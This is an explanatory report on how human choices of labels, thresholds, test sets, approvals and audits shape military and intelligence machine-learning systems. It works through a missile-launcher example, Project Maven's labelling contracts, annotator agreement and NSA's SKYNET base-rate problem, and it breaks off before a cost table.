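# Labels, error rates and audits: human decisions in the use of AI for national security

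## What do people decide when a security agency uses machine learning?

Military and intelligence agencies use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, to find objects in satellite and drone imagery, rank people or places by suspicion, and recommend targets. The US Defense Department's flagship system, Maven, dates from 2017. It detects and identifies objects in imagery and video so that military commands can locate them and direct analysts to unusual activity. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US executive branch for Congress.

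A machine-learning model usually produces a score, such as 0.87 for how closely a patch of ground resembles the examples of missile launchers it was trained on. People decide what counts as a launcher, how high a score must be before anyone looks, how many mistakes the agency will tolerate, what anyone may do in response to a match, and who may review the records afterwards.

To see where people make these decisions, suppose an agency wants a model that searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers. Researchers at the University of Missouri have published closely related work. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a model could speed up human searches of imagery. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020)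 added detectors for the parts of a site, including its launch vehicles.

### The category and its examples

In the invented agency, the programme office, which buys or builds the system, first decides what counts as a launcher, with advice from imagery analysts. It has to decide whether to include a launcher under a camouflage net, a decoy or an empty launch pad. The Missouri researchers treated empty pads both ways, training one detector on empty pads and another on pads with or without equipment. They also had to define a "group" of launch vehicles, and chose two or more standing roughly together.

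A team can also take its categories from a public dataset. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) started with the 60 classes in the xView dataset, then reduced the problem to aircraft or not aircraft. A team that uses an existing dataset this way also inherits its makers' decisions about borderline objects.

Annotators then label the images. A label is the category that a person, rule or database assigns to an item, here "launcher" or "no launcher". Scale AI, a company that markets AI tools to the military, describes a similar task about car parks near missile sites. It warns that if nobody labels the irrelevant vehicles, they are likely to interfere with the model's training, and the finished model is likely to raise false alarms.

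Some labels are assigned by a rule instead of an annotator. Cannaday and colleagues had 101 known missile sites to use as positive examples. For negative examples, they labelled the ground five kilometres north, south, east and west of each site as not a site, which gave them 404. The rule is sensible and takes little work, but it assumes that there is no other missile site at any of those locations.

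The developers train the model on these images, adjusting it until its scores match the labels as closely as they can manage. They or the testers set aside other labelled images for the test. The answers they treat as correct, in training or in testing, are called the ground truth, although they are not always correct. The Missouri search area held 16 known missile sites, including two newer ones that the 2017 search had found. A tester who scored that search against the older list of sites would have counted both discoveries as mistakes.

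### The test and the threshold

Testers run the model on images it was not trained on and compare its output with the ground truth. They need a threshold, the score above which an output counts as a match. A false positive is an image without a launcher that the model flags, and a false negative is an image with a launcher that the model misses. The invented agency's testers use 1,000 images, 100 of which show a launcher, and try three thresholds on the same model.

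| Threshold | Launchers flagged (true positives) | Launchers missed (false negatives) | Empty images flagged (false positives) | Empty images passed over (true negatives) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | 180 | 720 | 35% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 | 67% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 891 | 89% | 70% |

Precision is the share of flagged images that really hold a launcher: true positives divided by all positives, true and false. At a threshold of 0.5 the model flags 135 images and is right about 90, so precision is 90/135, or two-thirds. Recall, which engineers in this field also call the probability of detection, is the share of real launchers that the model finds, here 90 out of 100. The false positive rate has a different denominator again. It is the share of all empty images that the model wrongly flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. An official who hears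 "5% false positives" and takes it to mean that 95% of the flagged images hold launchers has made a serious mistake, since a third of them are empty. (Precision would be lower still over real territory, where far fewer than one image in ten holds a launcher.)

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the agency raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, its analysts get 36 fewer false alarms, but it misses 20 more launchers. If the agency lowers it to 0.3 instead, it finds eight more launchers but also gets 135 more false alarms. A better model or better images could reduce both kinds of error at once.

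Adding a second filter can involve the same trade-off. Mobility Engineering's *Study Uses AI to Estimate Unexploded Bombs from Vietnam War* describes a search of an area where a human coder had found 177 bomb craters. The model's first stage detected 157 of them, along with 1,142 crater-like features that bombs had not made. The second stage removed 96% of those false positives but also lost five real craters. These counts imply that precision rose from about 12% to about 77%, while recall fell from 89% to 86%. Most people would accept that trade-off when estimating how many bombs remain in the ground, but someone planning to walk across the field might want the five lost craters included.

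In published work the engineers usually choose the threshold, often by formula. Cannaday and colleagues set a cut-off of 0.9 for whole missile sites and 0.99 for their components, then chose further thresholds by maximising a quantity called F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P+R). *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), which describes a system that analysts supply with example images, likewise gives its accuracy figures at the maximum F1. The formula looks neutral. Written out in counts, however, it is

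F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. One missed launcher weighs exactly as much as one false alarm. In the table F1 comes to 0.52, 0.77 and 0.78 from the lowest threshold to the highest, so a developer who follows the formula will pick 0.9 and miss 30 launchers in 100. A commander with troops in range of those launchers would probably choose differently. So would a commander who intended to strike flagged sites with little further checking, for whom even nine false alarms might be too many. The right threshold depends on what happens after the match, and the people who tune the model may not know.

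Testers make a less visible choice when they pick the test images. When Cannaday and colleagues trained and tested their launch-vehicle detector against nearby empty ground, it found 99.7% of the vehicles. When they added missiles and empty launch pads, which look rather like launch vehicles from above, to the negative examples, the figure fell to 97.5%. Misses rose from about three in a thousand to 25 in a thousand because the researchers had made the comparison harder. Geography also matters. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learns to recognise flooded buildings from images of Houston and may do poorly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs. If the agency's testers have only desert images, they can measure recall only in deserts.

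### Approval, use and review

An approving official reads the test results and decides whether the system may go into service, for which tasks and where. Lawyers advise on whether the intended use is lawful. GAO found that in the US Defense Department, a central office under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer sets policy and guidance for responsible use, while the military services and defence agencies carry it out. Their officials also work under time pressure, because the department's January 2026 strategy prioritizes fast adoption.

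After headquarters approves a system, people in the field still have many decisions to make. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to set criteria for when a unit may use a system and to withdraw it when conditions change. They also recommend that operators train and qualify on the software, that leaders regularly certify the unit using it, and that the unit have an AI safety officer, who could record errors and harms. They note that all their recommendations concern people rather than technology.

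Once the launcher model is running, an analyst opens each flagged image and confirms or dismisses it. If the analyst confirms a launcher, a commander decides whether to ask for another satellite pass, move troops out of range or, usually with a lawyer's advice, order a strike. The more images the threshold lets through, the less carefully the analyst can check each one. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy would still make 88,000 errors over an area of 10,000 square kilometres, and they worry about "error fatigue" among the people who must sort through them. In the 2017 study, human reviewers checked some 2,100 candidate sites in about 42 minutes, or little more than a second each, which was 81 times faster than an unaided search. A review that quick may well be enough to pick sites for closer study, but it would be a poor basis for a strike.

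Review is the last step, and it may not happen. Overseers such as inspectors general, legislators and audit offices can reconstruct a decision only if someone recorded the score, the threshold, the model version and the name of the person who confirmed the match. GAO asked officials from ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were still at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty.

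The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting their privacy and civil liberties obligations when their organisations use AI. An agency head may therefore have to answer for the effects of a threshold that an engineer chose by formula.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The launcher model is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data or recommends an action that a person may accept or reject. Probasco and colleagues distinguish these systems from software that physically controls a weapon, for instance by guiding a missile in the last seconds of flight or steering a swarm of drones.

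The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The distinction depends on who selects the target and depends little on how sophisticated the software is. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary in Just Security, gives the example of the Altius, an Anduril drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. According to Anduril's chief executive, an operator in practice makes the final decision on each engagement, so the military uses a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous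 one.

US policy does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each engagement (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*), though many people believe it does. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that US diplomats have described as deliberately flexible. The White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of its June memorandum, but no revised text seems to have been published by early December 2026.

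Decision support does not fit this scheme well. If a commander picks a launcher from the model's list and orders a conventional missile onto its coordinates, a person has chosen the target and no autonomous weapon has been used. Yet the programme office's definition and the engineer's threshold determined which sites were on the list. Just Security similarly notes that in the war in Iran, AI has automated or advised on steps before and after the firing of a weapon, and that rules centred on the weapon may not cover those steps. The rules on autonomous weapons would not cover most of the important decisions, at least for the launcher model.

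### Relying on the model too much or too little

A person with the authority to reject a recommendation may still accept a wrong one. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the analyst confirms one of the 45 empty images because the model flagged it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. For example, an analyst who has come to depend on the flags never opens one of the ten images that the model missed, even though a launcher is in plain view.

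The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that should have been followed. Here the analyst dismisses some of the 90 correct matches, perhaps after a morning of false alarms. Kahn and colleagues include a naval case in which a bias against the automation did harm. Analysts may learn to dismiss flags if the threshold is low, or to assume that unflagged images are safe if it is high. A tester who measures only the model will see neither effect, because precision and recall describe the software's output before anyone acts on it.

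Three questions need answers for any machine learning system that a security agency uses. Who sets the labels that everyone later uses to count errors? Who accepts the errors, and does that person know what will happen after a match? And who, other than the people who built or operated the system, can audit the labels, the threshold and how people used them?

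## Who sets the labels?

A label may describe what an object looks like, such as "truck". It may also state what a person or place is, such as "combatant" or "military facility", or predict what someone will do, which is usually what an analyst means by "threat". A training file can hold all three kinds in the same column, and a model learns them by the same procedure. But some labels are much harder to check than others, and some depend far more on law and policy.

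### Appearance, status and intent

Suppose a drone films a man digging beside a road at night. The label "person with a shovel" describes appearance. If two annotators disagree about it, a supervisor can zoom in or play the rest of the video. Somebody has to decide whether a pickaxe counts as a shovel, but after that annotators can mostly choose the label by looking at the footage.

"Insurgent" is a label of status, so even a sharp image is not enough to assign it. The annotator also needs other facts, such as whom the man works for, and a rule about which facts count. Part of that rule comes from law. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about what "direct" covers. Driving an ammunition truck is the standard hard case. Under the same treaty, a site is a military objective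 only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reads some of these terms more broadly. A warehouse could meet the test for sites in March and fail it in June without any change visible to a satellite. Status labels therefore go out of date, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames an outdated label for the deaths at an Iranian school.

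"About to plant a bomb" is a label of intent. Nobody can check it when the annotator assigns it, because the event has not happened. If soldiers then kill the man, nobody will learn what he would have done. Explosives in his bag would support the label, but an empty bag would not refute it, since he might have been preparing a hole for someone else's bomb. Labeling someone a "threat" also involves a policy choice about how likely and how soon the harm must be. A checkpoint guard and an office that compiles a watch list would reasonably set different thresholds, yet both might enter the same word in a database.

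A few months after Maven began, Allen (2017) pointed out that the stakes are fairly low when software counts cars in drone video. They are much higher when the same video helps decide whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities and may be attacked. The two uses are also connected. If a database lists a compound as military, an analyst may reasonably treat each truck inside the fence as military. If that label is wrong, the error spreads to every truck, even though the model correctly identified them as trucks.

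### Project Maven's first labels

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 to help analysts get through drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. His founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (2017), set out three steps for the team, starting with a data-labelling effort and the accompanying algorithms.

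The Department of Defense chose the categories. In its *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said it would start with 38 classes of object that the military needed to detect, especially in that campaign. He called preparing the data "inherently governmental", a term US officials use for work that the government must do itself. He said that analysts and engineers were cleaning up the data, and that a labelling company would provide services so that the department's own workforce could label it.

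Some of the labelling was done much further from the government. The Intercept (2019) reported from internal emails that Google, an early partner, sent images and instructions to a crowd-work company called CrowdFlower (later Figure Eight) in October 2017. Google's engineers improved the guidelines over the following month. An account executive at Figure Eight confirmed that the annotators did not know they were working for Google or the military. Crowd-work sites of this kind paid as little as $1 an hour. Figure Eight had many workers in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States, but The Intercept does not report which countries the Maven annotators worked in.

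These workers labelled objects by appearance, and telling a building from a tree takes no military training. But an annotator who doesn't know what the labels are for has no reason to ask about a borderline case that would matter to a drone crew. Maven's developers also heard from military analysts who tried early versions and, according to Allen, quickly told them when they were on the wrong track. By December 2017, when the first algorithms went into use, people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January.

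Google left the project in 2018 after protests by its employees, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main industry partner. In 2022 the Pentagon split the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took charge of the computer-vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the software licences and managed the text-based functions, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

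### The labelling contracts

NGA buys most of this labour from contractors. In July 2024 it gave Scale AI a one-year, $24 million contract to label data for Maven, as a bridge to a larger programme called Sequoia. NGA's *Contract Announcements* records the award of Sequoia to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020, on 25 September 2025. The contract has a ceiling of $708.3 million and runs for three years, with an option for four more, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). A ceiling is the most the government may order, so actual spending could be far lower. If NGA spent the full amount over seven years, it would pay about $101 million a year, roughly four times the rate of the bridge contract.

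Breaking Defense reported in *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* that NGA officials called Sequoia the largest US government project of its kind. The partners include BAE Systems and the satellite company Vantor. NGA (2024) said the work would support Maven's computer vision, language processing and office automation for both NGA and the Defense Department. It posted the full request for proposals on a classified website, so outsiders can't see the detailed terms.

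Job advertisements give a fair idea of who labels the data. Enabled Intelligence's *Data Annotator Apprenticeship* offers $20 to $24 an hour for full-time work in the company's Virginia office. Applicants must be US citizens who could obtain a Secret clearance. A high-school diploma and previous labelling experience are desirable but optional, because the company trains its apprentices to annotate satellite images, drone video and radar images. Its *Geospatial AI Data Annotator*, for a job that includes classified data, requires eligibility for a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. The company also agreed with a disability charity to recruit and train 100 neurodiverse annotators through a labelling bootcamp (Melwood, 2024). Scale AI had drawn on a similar mix in St. Louis, where its *Scale STL* reports more than 200 local recruits with no AI experience and more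 than 50 geospatial analysts.

More senior staff settle the difficult cases. At Enabled Intelligence, quality-control analysts mark errors, then a subject-matter expert makes the final check before delivery. The company's *Geospatial Imagery Analysis SME* (2026) calls for at least five years as an imagery analyst, formal training and an active Top Secret clearance. The expert also reviews the ontology (the list of categories and their definitions) and its borderline cases at the start of a project. Figure Eight Federal's *Data Labeling POD Technical Lead (Secret)* describes a comparable job at another contractor. The technical lead helps refine the categories, documents borderline cases and assists with calibration sessions, in which annotators typically label the same items and compare their answers. So the government may choose "launcher" as a category, but contractors' employees help decide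 whether it includes a launcher under a net.

Enabled Intelligence's reviewers must ensure that labels meet a contract standard of at least 95% accuracy, so a delivery of a million labels could contain 50,000 errors and still pass. The company does not explain in the advertisement how it calculates the figure, and the method matters for rare objects. If launchers made up 2% of the labels, annotators could mislabel every launcher and still score 98% overall. A separate standard for each category would prevent this. The reviewers also measure accuracy against their own judgement, which is reasonable for "truck" but less so for "military facility".

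The government seems to own the results. A Marine Corps message of October 2026 describes the Maven Smart System, the software that displays Maven's detections to users, as a government-owned and contractor-operated commercial platform whose data and interfaces belong to the Defense Department. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* relays that description from DefenseScoop. The department's ownership of the data presumably covers the labels, although Sequoia's terms on ownership are not public. NGA plans to manage labels, models and detections on one platform, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. That could let a reviewer trace a bad detection back to the label behind it, provided that NGA also keeps the annotators' original answers and a record of who changed them.

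### When annotators disagree

If two people each label the same 100 images as "hostile" or "not hostile", the finished labels don't show where they disagreed, so each person's original answers are worth keeping.

| | Second annotator: hostile | Second annotator: not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: hostile | 20 | 10 |
| First annotator: not hostile | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 images, so their raw agreement is 80%. But two people who labelled at random would also agree fairly often. Each annotator calls 30% of the images hostile. If they did so independently of each other, both would say "hostile" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and "not hostile" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), which gives a chance agreement of 58%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

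κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a scale on which 0.52 is "moderate", though they admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary. The table is more alarming than that word suggests, because the second annotator disagrees with one in three of the first annotator's "hostile" labels.

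The model's training depends on how the team labels the 20 disputed images. The training file will have 20 hostile images if the "hostile" label requires both annotators' votes, and 40 if one vote is enough. The same images and annotators can therefore produce a model that treats hostility as twice as common, depending on a rule that its author may have considered a minor administrative detail. If a senior reviewer decides case by case instead, the total will fall between 20 and 40, and the model will learn to reproduce that reviewer's tendencies.

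The team could instead keep both votes. A model trained in the usual way on conflicting labels tends to score disputed images near 0.5, which at least reflects the doubt, and whoever sets the threshold then decides what happens to them. Or the team could discard the disputed images. The model would probably do better on a test that also left them out, since only the easy cases would remain, but it would then encounter the hard ones for the first time in the field.

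### A rule that everyone can follow

When labelers disagree, the usual remedy is a clearer rule. A clear enough rule could raise kappa to 1 without making the labels true. A reported US practice for counting the dead after drone strikes illustrates this difference between agreement and accuracy.

In May 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the New York Times reported, citing several Obama administration officials, that the government in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, saying that people near known terrorist activity or with a senior al-Qaeda figure were probably up to no good.

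The government denied having such a rule. In a fact sheet of May 2013, the White House stated that not all military-age males near a target were deemed to be combatants. The Director of National Intelligence repeated the denial in July 2016, when he published an estimate of 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths in 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015. He reported that estimates from non-governmental organisations ranged from 200 to slightly more than 900, and attributed the difference partly to intelligence that only the government had.

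It is hard to choose between these accounts without the case files. The reporters' sources were unnamed, but there were several of them. The denials exclude a blanket rule for "all" such men, but not a weaker presumption in the same direction. Practice may also have changed between 2012 and 2013. Either way, officials had to give each unidentified dead man some label, and their choice of default would have affected the published count of civilian deaths.

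The dispute concerns casualty counts, and there is no public evidence that anyone trained a model on them. But it is easy to work out what such a model would learn. Say a strike kills ten people, seven of them men of military age, and intelligence identifies one of the seven as an insurgent. Under the reported rule the file shows seven combatants. Any two annotators would agree on them, because the rule requires only an estimate of age and sex. A model that flagged every adult man near a target would then score 100% on both precision and recall. Only one of its seven matches would rest on evidence about what the man had done. Testers could not discover the problem from the test, since the same rule produced the answers. (Press accounts of the labels behind Israel's Lavender system raise a similar worry about who counted as a militant.)

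An accurate file would need a third category, "unknown", for six men. Programme offices may not like this, because a model trained on such labels will often return "unknown".

### The Maven Smart System today

"Maven" now refers to a whole programme, including the models that recognise objects. People use the models' output through the Maven Smart System (MSS), Palantir-built software that combines drone video, satellite imagery, intelligence reports and other feeds on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in a video, the software draws a yellow box around it. The user can confirm or reject the label, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Albergotti reports that MSS can also suggest possible targets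 and help rank them.

The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

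Responsibility for MSS has moved as well. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record, with its own established place in the budget, by the end of September. He gave the CDAO 30 days to take over oversight of the system from NGA, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that he also moved the job of authorising official, who approves systems to run on military networks, from NGA to the Pentagon's research and engineering branch. Sequoia, however, is an NGA contract. Unless that changes, NGA will buy the labels while the CDAO oversees the software in which people act on them, so a user's complaint about a category will have to pass from the CDAO to NGA.

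Stanley has credited MSS with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or about 340 a day. CSIS argues that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The public evidence supports the claim about speed much better than the claim about quality. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a large saving of labour, but it is not a measure of how many labels were right. Computer vision also may not have found most of the 13,000 targets. Albergotti's sources say that the military mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while people compile the lists of fixed sites over many years.

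### Categories in a language model

MSS also includes large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and respond to written requests. According to CSIS, these models can answer analysts' questions about documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first such model in the system. Its place became uncertain in 2026, when the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

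A conventional classifier can assign only the categories on its list. If Maven's 38 classes did not include "ambulance", the model could not label anything an ambulance until someone labeled examples and retrained it. With a language model, a user can create a category by typing it.

Whoever writes the model's instructions partly chooses the category. "List the vehicles that may be hostile" and "list the vehicles from which someone has fired" will produce different lists from the same reports. If nobody defines "hostile", the model's interpretation will depend on how people used the word in its training text, which includes books and websites that have nothing to do with the law of war.

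Labels can also come from fine-tuning examples, which are sample requests with approved answers that developers use to adjust a model after its main training. If the approved answers label every armed man hostile, the model will tend to do the same, even where carrying a rifle is normal. Developers also write grading rules to score a model's answers in training or testing. A rule that deducts a point for each missed threat but nothing for a false alarm rewards reporting too many threats, so it in effect sets a low threshold for reporting one.

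This changes who sets the label. According to CSIS's account of Palantir's documentation, a tool called Maven Logic lets people build, test and release functions based on language models without writing code. A staff officer could presumably use it to define "hostile" in a sentence and share the result with colleagues. That would be quick and often useful, but a reviewer would have no labelled images to inspect, only the sentence, and only if someone had saved the version in use at the time. According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy makes "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI. A test of the model alone probably could not establish objectivity about a word that users define for themselves.

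Testing still depends on people, because finding out which of two instructions works better requires a set of cases with trusted answers. Preparing that set again involves annotators, disputes and a tie-breaking rule. Even this work is becoming partly automated. In 2026, ExecutiveBiz reported that Enabled Intelligence had brought in a subcontractor, Seekr, to build AI agents that speed up both labelling and quality checks. The company says it will preserve its accuracy standards, and it may well do so for trucks and aircraft. But two agents built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so they could agree on 99 images out of 100 and their kappa would still be very weak evidence of whether either was right.

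## What does an error rate mean when real targets are rare?

Suppose a vendor tells the invented agency that its launcher model is "99% accurate", meaning that it classifies 99% of launchers and 99% of empty images correctly. An official can't work out from that figure alone how many of the flagged images will hold a launcher, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of real matches in the whole population searched.

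In the agency's test set, 100 of the 1,000 images showed a launcher. On that set the 99% model would flag 99 launchers and nine empty images, so about 92% of its flags would be right. Now the agency runs it over a whole province, on a million images of which 100 show a launcher. The model again finds 99 launchers, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 empty images, or about 9,999 of them. Only about 1% of its flags are right, although the model is exactly the same. If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

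precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

When the base rate π is very small, false alarms outnumber real matches unless the false positive rate f is also very small. Even a model with near-perfect recall needs f to be about as low as π for half of its flags to be correct.

### SKYNET

SKYNET was a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that scored mobile phones in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled that of al-Qaeda couriers. Most of what the public knows about it comes from NSA's *SKYNET*, a set of 20 slides dated 5 June 2012, which The Intercept published in May 2015.

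NSA's analysts had only seven positive examples, all pairs of phone and SIM numbers that belonged to known couriers. For negative examples, they drew 100,000 Pakistani phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. The software compared phones on 80 features, including travel, since the couriers moved around more than the typical phone user. To test a method, the analysts held out one pair at a time, trained on the rest, and checked how the held-out pair scored against the random phones.

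Their first method measured how much each phone's data differed from the average courier's. With the threshold set to catch half the couriers, it also flagged 20% of the random phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut that to 0.18%. The analysts then added training examples, which cut it to 0.008%. All three rates apply at 50% recall, and the analysts wrote on one slide that the false alarm rates are very low "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

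The NSA ran its classifiers on about 55 million "selectors", its term for phone identifiers. This is not a count of people, though press accounts often reported it as one. One person may use several SIM cards, and a courier has good reason to. At a false positive rate of 0.008%, the classifiers would wrongly flag about 4,400 of the 55 million phones, and at 0.18% they would wrongly flag about 99,000.

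Calculating precision also requires the number of real couriers, which the slides do not give. The last column below assumes 2,000 courier phones, a figure invented for the calculation.

| Method | False positive rate at 50% recall | False positives among 55 million phones | Precision if 2,000 phones belong to couriers (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier | 20% | 11 million | 0.009% |
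| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1% |
| Random forest with extra training examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 19% |

In the bottom row the model finds 1,000 of the 2,000 courier phones and flags 4,400 others, so its precision is 1,000/5,400, or about 19%. With 200 courier phones it would be about 2%, and with 20,000 about 69%. Anyone who quotes a single precision for SKYNET is therefore mostly quoting a guess about how many couriers there were. (On the 2,000 assumption the model makes 5,400 errors in all. A program that flagged nobody would make only 2,000, and so would be more "accurate".)

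Both error rates are uncertain because they rest on small counts. An error rate of 0.008% on 100,000 phones is eight phones. By the usual statistical standard, a count of eight is consistent with a true average of about three to 16, which would mean roughly 1,900 to 8,700 false positives among the 55 million. The recall figure rests on only seven pairs. If a detector finds four of seven couriers, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. NSA also already knew about those seven couriers, and the ones it had not noticed may have behaved differently. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) relayed data scientist Patrick Ball's criticism of the training and testing.

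One flaw in the test may make NSA's model look less accurate than it was. If 2,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random draw of 100,000 would include three or four of them, and the model would catch about two. So perhaps two of the eight "false alarms" were in fact couriers' phones.

The extra training examples are the weakest part. The analysts searched NSA's own intelligence reports for the word "courier" together with an internal code, pulled out the phone numbers, and kept the mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. A phone number can appear in such a report because its owner is a courier, is a courier's cousin, or was wrongly suspected by an earlier analyst. The analysts also chose these phones for their travel and then used them to train a model that scores travel, so the label partly repeats what the model was supposed to find. The new examples did not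 improve every measure. NSA also calculated the mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by each held-out courier's place in the ranking, and it got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

### Leads or targets?

NSA had some evidence that the model worked outside the test. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the agency had chosen them for surveillance. A random 500 would have included 0.64 on average, so the model did about 33 times better than chance. But this measures agreement with NSA's earlier suspicions, which could be wrong in the same way as the model. The slides contain very little about the other 479 phones.

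The best-known high scorer shows how hard it can be to say what counts as an error. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the top score went to one that NSA thought probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide describes him as an Al Jazeera employee and a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, Zaidan has "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. Nextgov points out that he often travelled to conflict areas to report. A journalist who meets militants could easily travel in the same pattern as someone who carries their messages. If his denial is true, the model detected the pattern accurately but the label "courier" was false.

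Some early coverage suggested that the scores had led officials to send drones after innocent people. The science writer Martin Robbins disputed this in the Guardian and questioned whether SKYNET informed targeting decisions at all. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says officials probably did not pick targets from the scores alone, and more likely used metadata analysis as one source among several. The slides call the findings preliminary and do not describe anyone acting on a score. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that NSA might since have refined or abandoned the method. When SPYSCAPE asked whether the agency still used SKYNET or a variant, it got no reply.

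If the scores were only leads, 19% precision would be very good. On the invented figures, a random phone has a one in 27,500 chance of belonging to a courier, while a flagged phone has about a one in five chance. But using scores as leads is defensible only if someone then looks for independent evidence and drops the phones for which there is none. Just Security warns that officials who invest heavily in metadata, and have few sources on the ground, may come to treat association with suspects as participation in hostilities. A lead can also harm an innocent person, since the natural next step is to monitor their phone.

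### Costs and thresholds

How probable does a match have to be before anyone should flag it? Let p be the probability that a case is real, F the cost of a false positive and N the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the analyst flags the case, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If she lets it pass, she is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is pN. Flagging is cheaper when

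(1 − p)F < pN,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + N).

With F = 9 and N = 1, she should flag a case only when its probability exceeds 9/10. With F = 1 and N = 9, she should flag any case whose probability exceeds 1/10. Only the ratio of F to N matters, so F = 90 and N = 10 give the same threshold as F = 9 and N = 1.

The next table applies the rule to the agency's test of its own launcher model. It shows the total cost of the errors that the testers counted at each threshold, under four invented pairs of costs, with the lowest total in bold. For example, at a threshold of 0.9 the model made nine false positives and 30 false negatives. In the first row, each false positive costs 9 and each false negative costs 1, so the total is 9 × 9 + 30 × 1 = 111.

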